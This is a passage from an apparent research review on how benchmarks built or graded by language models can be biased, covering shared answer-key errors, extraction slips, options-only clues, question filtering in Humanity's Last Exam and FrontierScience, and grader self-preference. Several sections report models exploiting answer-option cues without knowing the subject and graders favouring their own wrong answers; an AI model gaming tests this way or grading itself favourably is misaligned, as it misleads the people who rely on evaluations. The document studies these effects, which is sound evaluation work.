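If a team instead uses a model from a company outside the comparison to write the answer key, Birch loses the advantage of having written it. But the new key will have its own errors, and Alder, Birch and Cedar will repeat them at different rates.

Kim and colleagues used one HELM model's answers as the key and scored the other models against it. Compared with scores from the real key, models less accurate than the one that supplied the answers scored too high, especially if they came from the same company, and more accurate models scored too low. Where the key is wrong, a weak model is seldom right, so it loses little credit, and it gains credit whenever it repeats the error. A strong model is often right on those questions but gets no credit for it. A benchmark with a weaker model's errors in its key will therefore understate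 the lead of the best models.

Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when nine models, working without a key, marked free-form answers from 39 models. Each marker effectively used its own knowledge as the key. Every marker gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

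Shared errors also limit what a comparison of two question writers can detect. In the industrial-engineering study, Wang and colleagues compared scores on questions written by Qwen and by Claude. If both question writers made the same mistake and the Qwen models repeated it in their answers, the Qwen models' scores would have risen on both sets, and the comparison would not have revealed the error.

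A question writer that is less similar to the answering model may also be less accurate. The open-weight models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shared few errors with the leading models, but they were also less accurate. A less accurate question writer may raise *e* enough to cancel the benefit of fewer shared errors.

Having several models vote on the answer key doesn't guarantee a correct key either, because models can make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A key set by majority vote would have been right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. Shared errors also limit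 Yuan and colleagues' remedy of revising each key in light of other models' answers.

Having experts write the keys does not make *e* small. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics answers in Humanity's Last Exam were incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. These rates may be unusually high because contributors kept only questions that leading models missed, which tends to raise the share of wrong keys. However, an expert's mistakes are less likely to match those of any particular model.

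### Errors in keys taken from papers

When a model extracts an answer key from a paper instead of writing it from memory, it can make errors that have little to do with its training. It may drop a condition, copy the wrong number or work from only part of the argument.

Such a mistake can lower the question writer's own score. If Birch had written the tomato key from the introduction alone and marked "heat kills the fungus" as correct, its own closed-book answer about sugar would have been graded wrong.

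Several teams have checked how often extraction goes wrong. In *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) used o3-mini to turn theorems from mathematics and computer science papers into questions with exact answers, then reviewed every question by hand. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) compared 40 statements extracted from theoretical computer science papers with the originals, after using 21 others to develop its method.

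Two more checks used official guidance instead of papers. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), reviewers read 800 questions made from British government health advice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that a model had drawn from the guidelines and that an automated verifier had accepted.

| Work | Source material | Share faulty | Main fault |
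|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics papers | 5.2% | No unique answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer science papers | 7.5% | No unique answer |
| *TCSAlgBench* | Theoretical computer science papers | 0 of 40 | None found |
| *Healthy LLMs?* | Health advice | 5.5% | A second option equally good |
| *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* | Cardiology guidelines | 3.2% | Altered thresholds or recommendations |

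Some of the samples are small. Finding no errors in 40 statements is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The cardiology experts found five errors in 100 claims, but the estimated error rate for all accepted claims is 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

Most of these faults are not factual errors by the question writer. If a question has two good answers, a model can lose a point for choosing the one the key leaves out. The question writer may still have an advantage on such questions, as with the ambiguous social-media comments.

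The cardiology errors are closer to what a multiple-choice key might contain. One claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Another raised a recommendation from the second-strongest category to the strongest. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a comparable problem in answers that models extracted from AI papers. Most often, the model confused whether higher or lower values of a measure were better, for instance by treating higher perplexity, a measure of prediction error, as an improvement.

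Slips of this kind may lower every model's score. Suppose 5% of keys contain one. A slip does not make the question harder, so a closed-book model might still answer 60% of those questions correctly and choose the key's wrong option on 15%. Its measured accuracy would fall by 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.15), or about 2 points. If all models lose about the same amount, their ranking does not change. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics platform MathArena, makes the general point that a noisy but unbiased measure ranks models correctly on average, whereas a biased one can misrank them even if it is accurate.

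For MathArena's ArXivMath test, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and filters questions from the abstracts of new papers, and a member of the MathArena team then reviews them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also takes the test, and scored 66.4%, just behind GPT-5.4's 67.0%. Random extraction errors would leave the two models in the same order on average, but a small advantage from shared errors could reverse it. Chance could also reverse the order, because the test has only 103 questions.

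The model that wrote a question is more likely to repeat an extraction error when answering it if it sees the paper again or if the question calls for judgement. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave the same cancer papers to several models and several experts. On most long-answer questions, the models' answers overlapped with each other about as much as the experts' did. When asked to identify a study's limitations, the models gave much more similar answers than the experts did. If a model writes the answer key for such a question, other models may match it more often than a competent scientist would.

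### When the paper itself is wrong or out of date

An answer key can match its paper perfectly and still be false, because the paper itself can be wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated the main results of 50 papers into a formal language that a computer can check, then used AI models to look for mistakes. The models found errors in the translations of 11 papers. In 7 others, the translation was faithful but the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Formal language requires every condition to be explicit, so neither figure is a good guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary exam questions.

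Most benchmark builders assume that their source papers are correct. Zhang and colleagues do so while acknowledging that some of the theorems they use may be wrong. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test depends on the same assumption. Its builders alter a published result to make it false and fail any model that claims to prove the altered version. If the published result was wrong, the altered one may be true, and a model could fail for a valid proof.

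Automated checks would catch only some of these errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a flawed result. Two checking methods each missed about 40% of the known errors, even after eight attempts per paper.

An error in a paper favours models that trained on it, whoever wrote the questions. Suppose the tomato botanists later find that a contaminated soil sample produced their sugar result. The benchmark would still give the point to a model that learned the original claim and deny it to one that learned the correction. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found this pattern in general-knowledge tests, where outdated keys marked current, correct answers as wrong. Two of the newer models it tested, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, were among the most affected.

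## Clues in wording, topics and answer options

A model can have an advantage on a test it wrote even if every answer in the key is right. The wording may be easier for it to interpret, the questions may mostly cover subjects it handles well, and the correct options may look different from the wrong ones. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, wording and topic choice together accounted for about a third of the explained self-bias in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding.

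Some of these clues help every language model. Suppose Birch writes the correct option of the tomato question as a full sentence, "The warm plant supplies the fungus with less sugar, so the fungus delivers less phosphorus", and makes each wrong option four words long. Any model that has learned to favour long, detailed options can then answer correctly, whether or not it is related to Birch.

At least in English, there is much stronger evidence that clues help language models in general than that they help the model that wrote the question.

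### Models that wrote, took and judged the same test

Machine translation is useful for studying the effects of wording because the test has no answer key that could contain errors. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts for each of six language directions (from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara). The instructions specified a topic, length and style for each text to keep the texts varied. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote a text also scored each translation of it from 1 to 6.

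The researchers converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, so that a generous judge and a strict one would be comparable. They then defined self-bias as a difference in average rank:

self-bias = (rank on own test) − (average rank on the other models' tests)

A negative value means that the model ranks better on its own test. These are the average ranks for the four directions into English:

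| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude's position changed the most, from first on its own test to last on the other two. Its average rank on those two was 1.67, so its self-bias was 1.12 − 1.67, or −0.55.

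This set-up combines the effects of writing and judging. To isolate writing, Xu and colleagues scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program that estimates translation quality. To isolate judging, they had the models judge translations of texts written by people.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
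| Judged the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound, but only Claude's figures clearly fit that conclusion. All three models showed more self-bias when they both wrote and judged than when they only wrote. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, however, judging alone produced more self-bias than the combination. The judging experiment used different texts, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

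Xu and colleagues suspected that models translate their own texts better because each model's writing is repetitive in its own way. They measured how many character sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the five closest matches for each text. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 against its own other texts and about 32 against the other models' texts, even though the topics varied. Across Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck in a loop, repeating the same phrase, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Gemini was slightly better than the other two models at clearing up these loops when it translated its own texts.

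If repetitiveness causes self-bias, removing the most repetitive texts should reduce it. The researchers tested this by keeping the 50 texts out of 200 that least resembled the same model's other texts, and comparing them with 50 chosen at random. When MetricX-QE scored the translations, the filter reduced self-bias from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, while Claude's went from −0.05 to +0.05. When the models also judged the translations, the filter still helped Gemini (−0.34 to −0.25) but made almost no difference to the other two. It is therefore unlikely to help much when a benchmark builder uses one model both to write the texts and to judge the translations.

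### Much less self-bias in English

Most science benchmarks are in English, so the results for English text are more relevant to them. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the effect of writing was 0.02 for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and −0.08 for Claude. Each model's texts were still slightly more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, but usually by less than before. Claude's margin over the closest other model was 2.2 points in Bemba and 0.1 in the English texts for the same language pair.

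Xu and colleagues attribute this to fluency. A model that writes English well can phrase the same thing in many ways, while in Bemba it relies on a few stock patterns. This is plausible, but reversing the direction also changed the language of the translations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the texts' language.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The three models wrote open-ended prompts for a chatbot, answered them and judged the answers, all in one language:

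| Language of the prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| Korean | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Bemba | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.18 |

Gemini and Claude had almost no self-bias in English or Korean. GPT-4.1 had about as much in those two languages as in Bemba, although Xu and colleagues describe the English and Korean results as near zero.

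Tied scores probably explain some of GPT-4.1's figure. On its English test, all three models got better average ranks than on the other tests. That can happen only if there are ties, because otherwise the three ranks always add up to 6. The other two models improved by about 0.11 on GPT-4.1's test, so GPT-4.1's advantage over them was closer to 0.09. For Korean, the same correction gives an advantage of about 0.14.

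Self-bias also mattered little when the models being tested were clearly weaker than the models running the test. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three open-weight models in the same order in Bemba, with Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. Gemini showed no sign of favouring Gemma, also a Google model. It gave Gemma an average rank of 1.13, between the 1.11 from GPT-4.1 and the 1.16 from Claude.

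These results suggest that a model's phrasing gives it only a small advantage on science questions in English. If the questions are multiple-choice and a program grades them by letter, the advantage from judging also disappears. The comparison of Qwen's and Claude's industrial-engineering questions is consistent with this, since it showed no gain for the Qwen models.

However, Xu and colleagues tested only three models and no science questions. Exam questions full of technical terms allow less variety than chat prompts, so a model's habits could be easier to recognise in them. A benchmark in a language that the question writer handles badly would deserve much more suspicion.

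### An exam about an invented gland

Clues that help all models are easiest to see when nobody can know the answers. For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), a physician made up a gland called the Glianorex and wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded it into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The models then wrote four-option questions from their textbooks, 264 by GPT-4 Turbo and 224 by Claude, and translated them into French.

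Fourteen models averaged 64% on the exam without seeing the textbooks. Two physicians each answered the same 100 English questions and scored 27%, about what they would get by guessing.

A test-taker could answer one of the published questions correctly without knowing anything about the gland, by matching the treatments to the patient's habits. The question asks how to assess and treat a man who works nights, gets little exercise, drinks alcohol and eats processed food. One option involves surgery, another involves a transplant, and a third covers diet and alcohol but leaves out his sleep and lack of exercise. The correct option is the longest, and it includes a supplement, an exercise plan, less disruption to his body clock, help with stress and no alcohol.

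The 37-point gap between models and physicians is a poor measure of how much clues help. Both physicians had passed at least one part of the US medical licensing exam in the previous five years, so they knew the format. But they told the researchers that the invented terms had forced them to guess, and nobody had asked them to look for clues. People who deliberately looked for clues might score much higher. A score from 100 questions also has a margin of error of about 9 points. It is safer to compare the models with the 25% expected from random guessing.

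The models did use general medicine to some extent. Griot and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when given only the answer options. The options alone were therefore enough for about 21 of the 45 points by which it beat chance.

The other 24 points depended on the question, but not on knowledge of the gland. In some of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented one, which sometimes worked but often misled it. An examiner might want to reward the ability to apply medical principles to an unfamiliar disease.

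In other passages, the model used only exam technique, preferring one option because specific answers are often correct in exams and another because it looked the most "constructed". The researchers read only some of its reasoning, and a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer, so these examples cannot show how often it used each method. The options it chose were not longer on average than the ones it rejected, so it apparently did not rely on length.

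**Does practice with exam questions help?** Meerkat is Mistral 7B with extra training on medical multiple-choice questions, none of them about the Glianorex. It scored 66% on GPT-4 Turbo's English questions, against 59% for the original Mistral, and 57% against 54% on Claude's. In French it did worse than Mistral on GPT-4 Turbo's questions and no better on Claude's. Meerkat may have learned how English exam questions work, but it may also have learned more medicine and lost some of its French.

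**Did the question writer have an advantage?** The study is a good test of this, because an invented subject rules out any benefit from prior knowledge of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's. The other thirteen models averaged 67% and 64%, so GPT-4 Turbo did about 7 points worse on its own questions than its lead on Claude's would predict. In French it did about 1 point better. With so few questions, both differences could be chance. The exam was far too easy for language models as a group, but there is no sign that it favoured the one that wrote it. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not among the models tested.)

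### Answering without seeing the question

Any builder of a multiple-choice benchmark can run an options-only control, as Griot and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3. The model gets the answer options without the question and has to pick one. If the options contain no clues to the correct answer, the model should do no better than chance.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this control with four open-weight models on three well-known tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models clearly beat always choosing the most common correct letter. They did best on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where one model scored 58.5%. HellaSwag was the only one of the three with correct answers written by people and wrong answers written by a model, so a difference in style may have revealed which answers were correct.

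Benchmarks made from papers can have the same weakness. If Birch copies the correct option from the botanists' text and makes up the other three, the correct option's wording may stand out.

The models could also have memorised the tests. To check, the researchers replaced the four answer options with identical or blank ones, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline, which makes exact memorisation an unlikely explanation. However, this check would miss a model trained on the same questions with the options in a different order.

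Newer models are better at answering from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test, without seeing the questions. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared models that write out their reasoning by default with models that do not. Given only the options, the worst reasoning model did better than the best of the others.

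**How much information the options contain.** Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without being given the question. They tested it on questions kept out of its training. It scored 39% on MMLU, whose questions come largely from human exams and where chance is 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the number up to ten and chance is 10%.

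The most relevant result for benchmarks made from papers comes from YourBench, a system in which a model writes both the question and all the answer options from a document. The trained model scored 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU and 39% on the original.

These figures show how much information the answer options contain, but an ordinary model may use less of it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Even a model that can exploit the options may not need to when it can see the question.

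A model can get a high options-only score even when the questions are sound. From the four options of the tomato question, a capable model could infer that the missing question asks why a root fungus stops helping in the heat, and then answer it using knowledge of plants.

Models often infer a missing question from its answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger examined cases where a model tried to guess the missing ARC question. The guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right, but only 9% of the time when its answer was wrong. They could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, although no guess reproduced the original word for word.

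*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a stricter check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and guess the question. The check flags an item only if the models get the answer right and the guessed question differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options, but the check flagged only 6%.

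The team then removed the flagged items from twelve benchmarks and rescored ten models. The ranking stayed the same, even though the top four models were within 2 points of one another, and no score moved by more than about half a point. This is good evidence that such clues do not distort those benchmarks much. But people wrote the questions in most of them, and the results from YourBench suggest that benchmarks written entirely by a model may have more clues to remove.

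Adding more wrong options, or harder ones, has not reliably stopped models from exploiting the answer options. Raman and colleagues found that most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, but reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro's options more successfully than other models exploited MMLU's.

Adding options can also introduce mistakes. The *BenchMarker* audit estimated that 22% of MMLU-Pro questions have an option marked wrong that is actually correct, up from 10% in MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key lists "zero", and a model added "does not change" as a wrong answer.

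In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), several models wrote wrong options for the same questions. Their options resembled one another and generally differed from those people wrote. The Qwen models' options were the most alike. A model that recognises machine-written options could therefore have an advantage whichever model wrote the test, and perhaps a slightly larger one if both models are from the same family.

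**Length.** A correct option that is longer than the others is one of the few clues a benchmark builder can find by counting. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that models that answer questions about images tend to treat a longer option as more likely to be right, especially when the options are hard to tell apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro's astronomy questions at first had correct options that were longer than the others.

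*MedQA-MM* (2026), a medical test with images, used GPT-5.4 to repair such questions by lengthening one or two wrong options. At least one of them had to be five or more characters longer than the correct option. GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave a question unchanged if the edit might alter its medical meaning.

**Help that an options-only control misses.** Options can also help a model that is given the question, because it can test each one or notice that its own answer is missing. Raman and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without options. Most models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options. Lucky guesses account for only part of this gap. Some of the rest came from models choosing the option closest to an answer they had worked out, but that explained only about a quarter of the cases in which a reasoning model needed the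 options to answer correctly.

A benchmark can pass an options-only control and still overstate how well models would answer without options. This matters a lot if the builders claim that a model can explain why warm soil ends the benefit of a root fungus, and much less if they claim only that it can recognise the explanation.

### What the question writer chooses to ask

A question writer also decides which parts of a paper the test will cover. From the tomato paper, Birch might write three questions about sugar and none about how the botanists measured phosphorus or established that the fungus had survived. If Birch is better at answering questions about mechanisms than about laboratory methods, this choice raises its score. Each question could still be clear and have the correct answer marked, so an expert who checks them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

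Suppose, for example, that the paper supports ten good questions. Birch and Alder can each answer six, but only four of those are the same. On all ten, both would score 60%. If Birch writes only the six questions it can answer, it would score 100% and Alder 67%. If Birch instead draws half its questions from those six and the other half at random from all ten, it would score 80% on average and Alder 63%. Both scores are too high, and two equally good models appear to be 17 points apart.

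There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The best available comes from a translation study in which Xu and colleagues had each model write either a text alone or a text with its own reference translation. Asking for both made the texts easier to translate well. On MetricX-QE, where lower is better, Gemini's score for Bemba improved from 8.5 to 2.7, though Claude's only improved from 4.1 to 3.9. Xu and colleagues infer that a model that has to supply a translation avoids writing anything it cannot translate.

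By the same reasoning, a model that must supply an answer key may avoid questions it cannot answer. But the translation results do not show that this favours the model that wrote the test, since simpler texts could be easier for every model. When the models wrote only the Bemba texts, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.59 to −0.52, but GPT-4.1's grew from −0.20 to −0.25 and Claude's from −0.62 to −0.76. If avoiding difficult material were a major cause of self-bias, it should have shrunk for all three models.

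Working from a paper should weaken the effect. Birch can read the correct answer in the botanists' results, so it need not avoid questions it would get wrong from memory. It may still skip a result that it finds hard to follow even while reading the paper. The industrial-engineering comparison, which found no gain, already includes any advantage the Qwen models got from Qwen's choice of questions about each text.

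## When models also select the questions or grade the answers

After Birch writes the questions, the team can also use a model to choose which drafts to keep and to grade the answers.

When benchmark builders use a model to filter questions, its score rises if they keep only the questions it gets right and falls if they keep only the ones it gets wrong. Keeping only the ones it gets wrong also lets through many questions with wrong answer keys. A model that grades answers may favour its own, but much of the favouritism researchers have measured reflects real differences in quality, or mistakes the grader would make about any model's answer.

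### Keeping the hits or the misses

Suppose the imaginary team has 1,000 draft questions, all with correct keys. Alder would score 70% on them, Birch 60% and Cedar 50%. The team has Birch answer every draft and uses the results to filter the questions. Alder can answer 480 of the 600 questions that Birch gets right and 220 of the 400 that it gets wrong. For Cedar, the numbers are 360 and 140.

| Questions kept | Number | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
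|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Those Birch got right | 600 | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Those Birch got wrong | 400 | 55% | 0% | 35% |

Keeping the hits is sensible because a key is probably right when a model independently reaches the same answer. But in this example, the filter moves Birch from second place to first. Builders who want a hard test keep the misses, which puts Birch last, 35 points behind a weaker model.

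Birch would not score exactly 0% or 100%, because a model's answers vary between attempts. If Birch missed 100 of the 400 questions through bad luck and would get half of those right on a second attempt, it would score 12.5% on the hard test. The filter mostly penalises errors a model makes consistently.

Models that make the same errors as Birch are also penalised. Kim and colleagues found that such models can come from other companies, so leaving Birch out of the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. Models released later are usually less affected, because the builders did not use those models' mistakes to choose the questions. Part of a new model's lead over the filter models can therefore be an artefact of how the questions were chosen, which makes progress look faster than it is.

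A milder filter does less damage. In *HeurekaBench*, for example, a question that defeated just one of the two filter models could stay.

### Why wrong keys survive

A filter model can miss a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. If the builders keep the questions it misses, they keep those with wrong answer keys along with the hard ones.

Suppose the team has 2,000 draft questions and 5% of them, or 100, have wrong answer keys. The filter model correctly answers 80% of the 1,900 questions with correct keys and disagrees with 95% of the wrong keys. The team keeps only the questions where the model's answer differs from the key, which are 380 with correct keys and 95 with wrong ones. Wrong keys make up 20% of these 475 questions, four times their share of the drafts.

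The general formula is:

share of wrong keys kept = *e* × *d* / [*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *a*)]

Here *e* is the share of drafts with wrong keys, *d* is how often the filter model disagrees with a wrong key, and *a* is its accuracy on the rightly keyed questions. With *e* at 5% and *d* at 95%, the result depends heavily on *a*:

| Filter model's accuracy on sound questions | Wrong keys if the misses are kept | Wrong keys if the hits are kept |
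|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 50% | 0.3% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, because a better model misses fewer of the sound questions but still disagrees with the answer key on the faulty ones. If a builder keeps only the questions that the best available model misses, half of the final test could be faulty even when only one in twenty draft questions was.

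Keeping only the questions where the filter model's answer matches the answer key removes almost all wrong keys, but it favours that model. The few wrong keys that remain are the worst kind for a fair comparison, because the filter model makes the same errors.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) filtered its questions by testing them on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. For a question with an exact answer to pass, every model had to get it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, at most one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

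About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts got through. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and the models disagreed with 95% of those keys, 3,325 faulty questions would have reached the human reviewers, about a quarter of all the questions they received. This is only a rough illustration of how much the reviewers might have had to catch, because the 5% is invented and contributors often reworked a question and tried again. The reviewers were experts, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

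In 2025, FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI-backed analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

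The exam's builders, Phan and colleagues, give lower figures than the audit. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public exam. In response to the audit, they also reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions, and put the rate there at about 18%. These estimates don't measure quite the same thing as the audit, since an expert can dispute an answer that the literature supports. Even 15.4% is high for an exam that people use to compare the best models.

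For *HLE-Verified*, researchers at Alibaba, with outside experts and several AI models, checked all 2,500 questions in the exam. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys.

The researchers then retested eight models on the text-only questions and listed detailed results for seven. Correcting the questions and keys raised those seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions where the correction could affect the score. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that those questions made up about 26% of the test. From that share, it is possible to estimate how the models did on everything else:

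| Model | Other questions (estimated) | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 8% | 43% |

The weaker models scored much higher on the corrected questions than on the rest, as the filter arithmetic would predict. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the corrected questions and about 24% on the others. An easy question with a wrong answer key looks hard, so it gets into the exam, and it becomes easy again when the key is corrected.

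There are at least two other explanations, though. The people who made the corrections could see answers from several AI models, which may have biased the new keys towards the answers models tend to produce. The other questions may also include many that the team couldn't settle, and some of their keys are probably still wrong. Checking a sample of the drafts that the filter rejected would be a better test, since those should contain far fewer wrong keys.

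The errors changed the size of the gaps between models more than their order. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, but apart from one tie the seven models finished in the same order as before. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, and one of them is among the seven. It gained 8.2 points, less than most of the others, so the corrections do not seem to have favoured it. (Its uncorrected scores are identical to Claude Opus 4.5's, which may be a copying error.)

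The filter's effect on the ranking is harder to see. In the original paper, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all scored under 10%. DeepSeek-R1 scored just above o1, but it was not one of the filter models and took only the text questions. The gap is so small that the filter alone could have put DeepSeek-R1 ahead. Phan and colleagues warn against treating small changes near zero as evidence of progress.

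### Two newer benchmarks built from questions that models missed

OpenAI used its own models to filter questions for the science benchmark *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Olympiad medallists and coaches wrote short-answer problems, and researchers wrote longer tasks based on the kind of work they do. Writers had to change any olympiad problem that OpenAI's internal models solved, and the team discarded or substantially changed any research task on which the models did well.

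The team says it expects the benchmark to be biased against those models relative to others, but it doesn't name the models or measure the bias. GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad problems with 77%, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-5.2 makes many of the same mistakes as the internal models, its real lead is larger than one point.

Every olympiad problem had at least one independent expert review and every research task had at least two, followed by a final check of the whole set. These checks should have removed many of the incorrect answer keys that the filter let through. The public version contains 100 olympiad problems, chosen from more than 500, and 60 research tasks, chosen from more than 200.

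Google used a much weaker filter for *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a collection of tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers tried each initial question four times on each of five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). A question qualified if any of the 20 attempts was wrong.

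A filter like this mostly removes questions that models almost never miss. If every model has a 1% chance of failing a question on each attempt, the question has an 18% chance of qualifying. If the chance of failure is 10%, the question has an 88% chance of qualifying.

This puts the panel models at little disadvantage, because most of the slips that let a question in will not recur. But the filter raises the failure rate for all models. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 drafts have a 1% failure rate and the other 200 have a 10% rate, for an average of 2.8%. The questions that qualify average 5.9%, about twice as high.

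The five best models in the published results answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Leading models therefore sometimes fail at simple tasks, but these figures probably overstate how often they fail at simple tasks in general, because the builders left out the initial questions that every panel model answered correctly.

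Although a question with a wrong key would almost always pass the filter, wrong keys are less of a concern here than in Humanity's Last Exam because anyone can check an answer such as the number of steaming mugs. Also, if the best models match 98% of the keys, no more than about 2% of the keys can be wrong, unless the models give the same wrong answers as the keys.

### Does a grader prefer its own answers?

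Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own answers above others that people judge to be equally good. In an influential early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles. They found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text.

When a model rates its own summaries above other models', it is hard to tell whether it is biased or its summaries are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. The researchers ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, because graders can favour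 whichever answer comes first.

They then looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct and calculated two rates:

- the legitimate share, which is how often the grader's own answer was the correct one when the grader preferred it
- the harmful rate, which is how often the grader preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right

The legitimate share and the harmful rate were both high for the strongest models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97%, but when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. This harmful rate was 73% in general knowledge.

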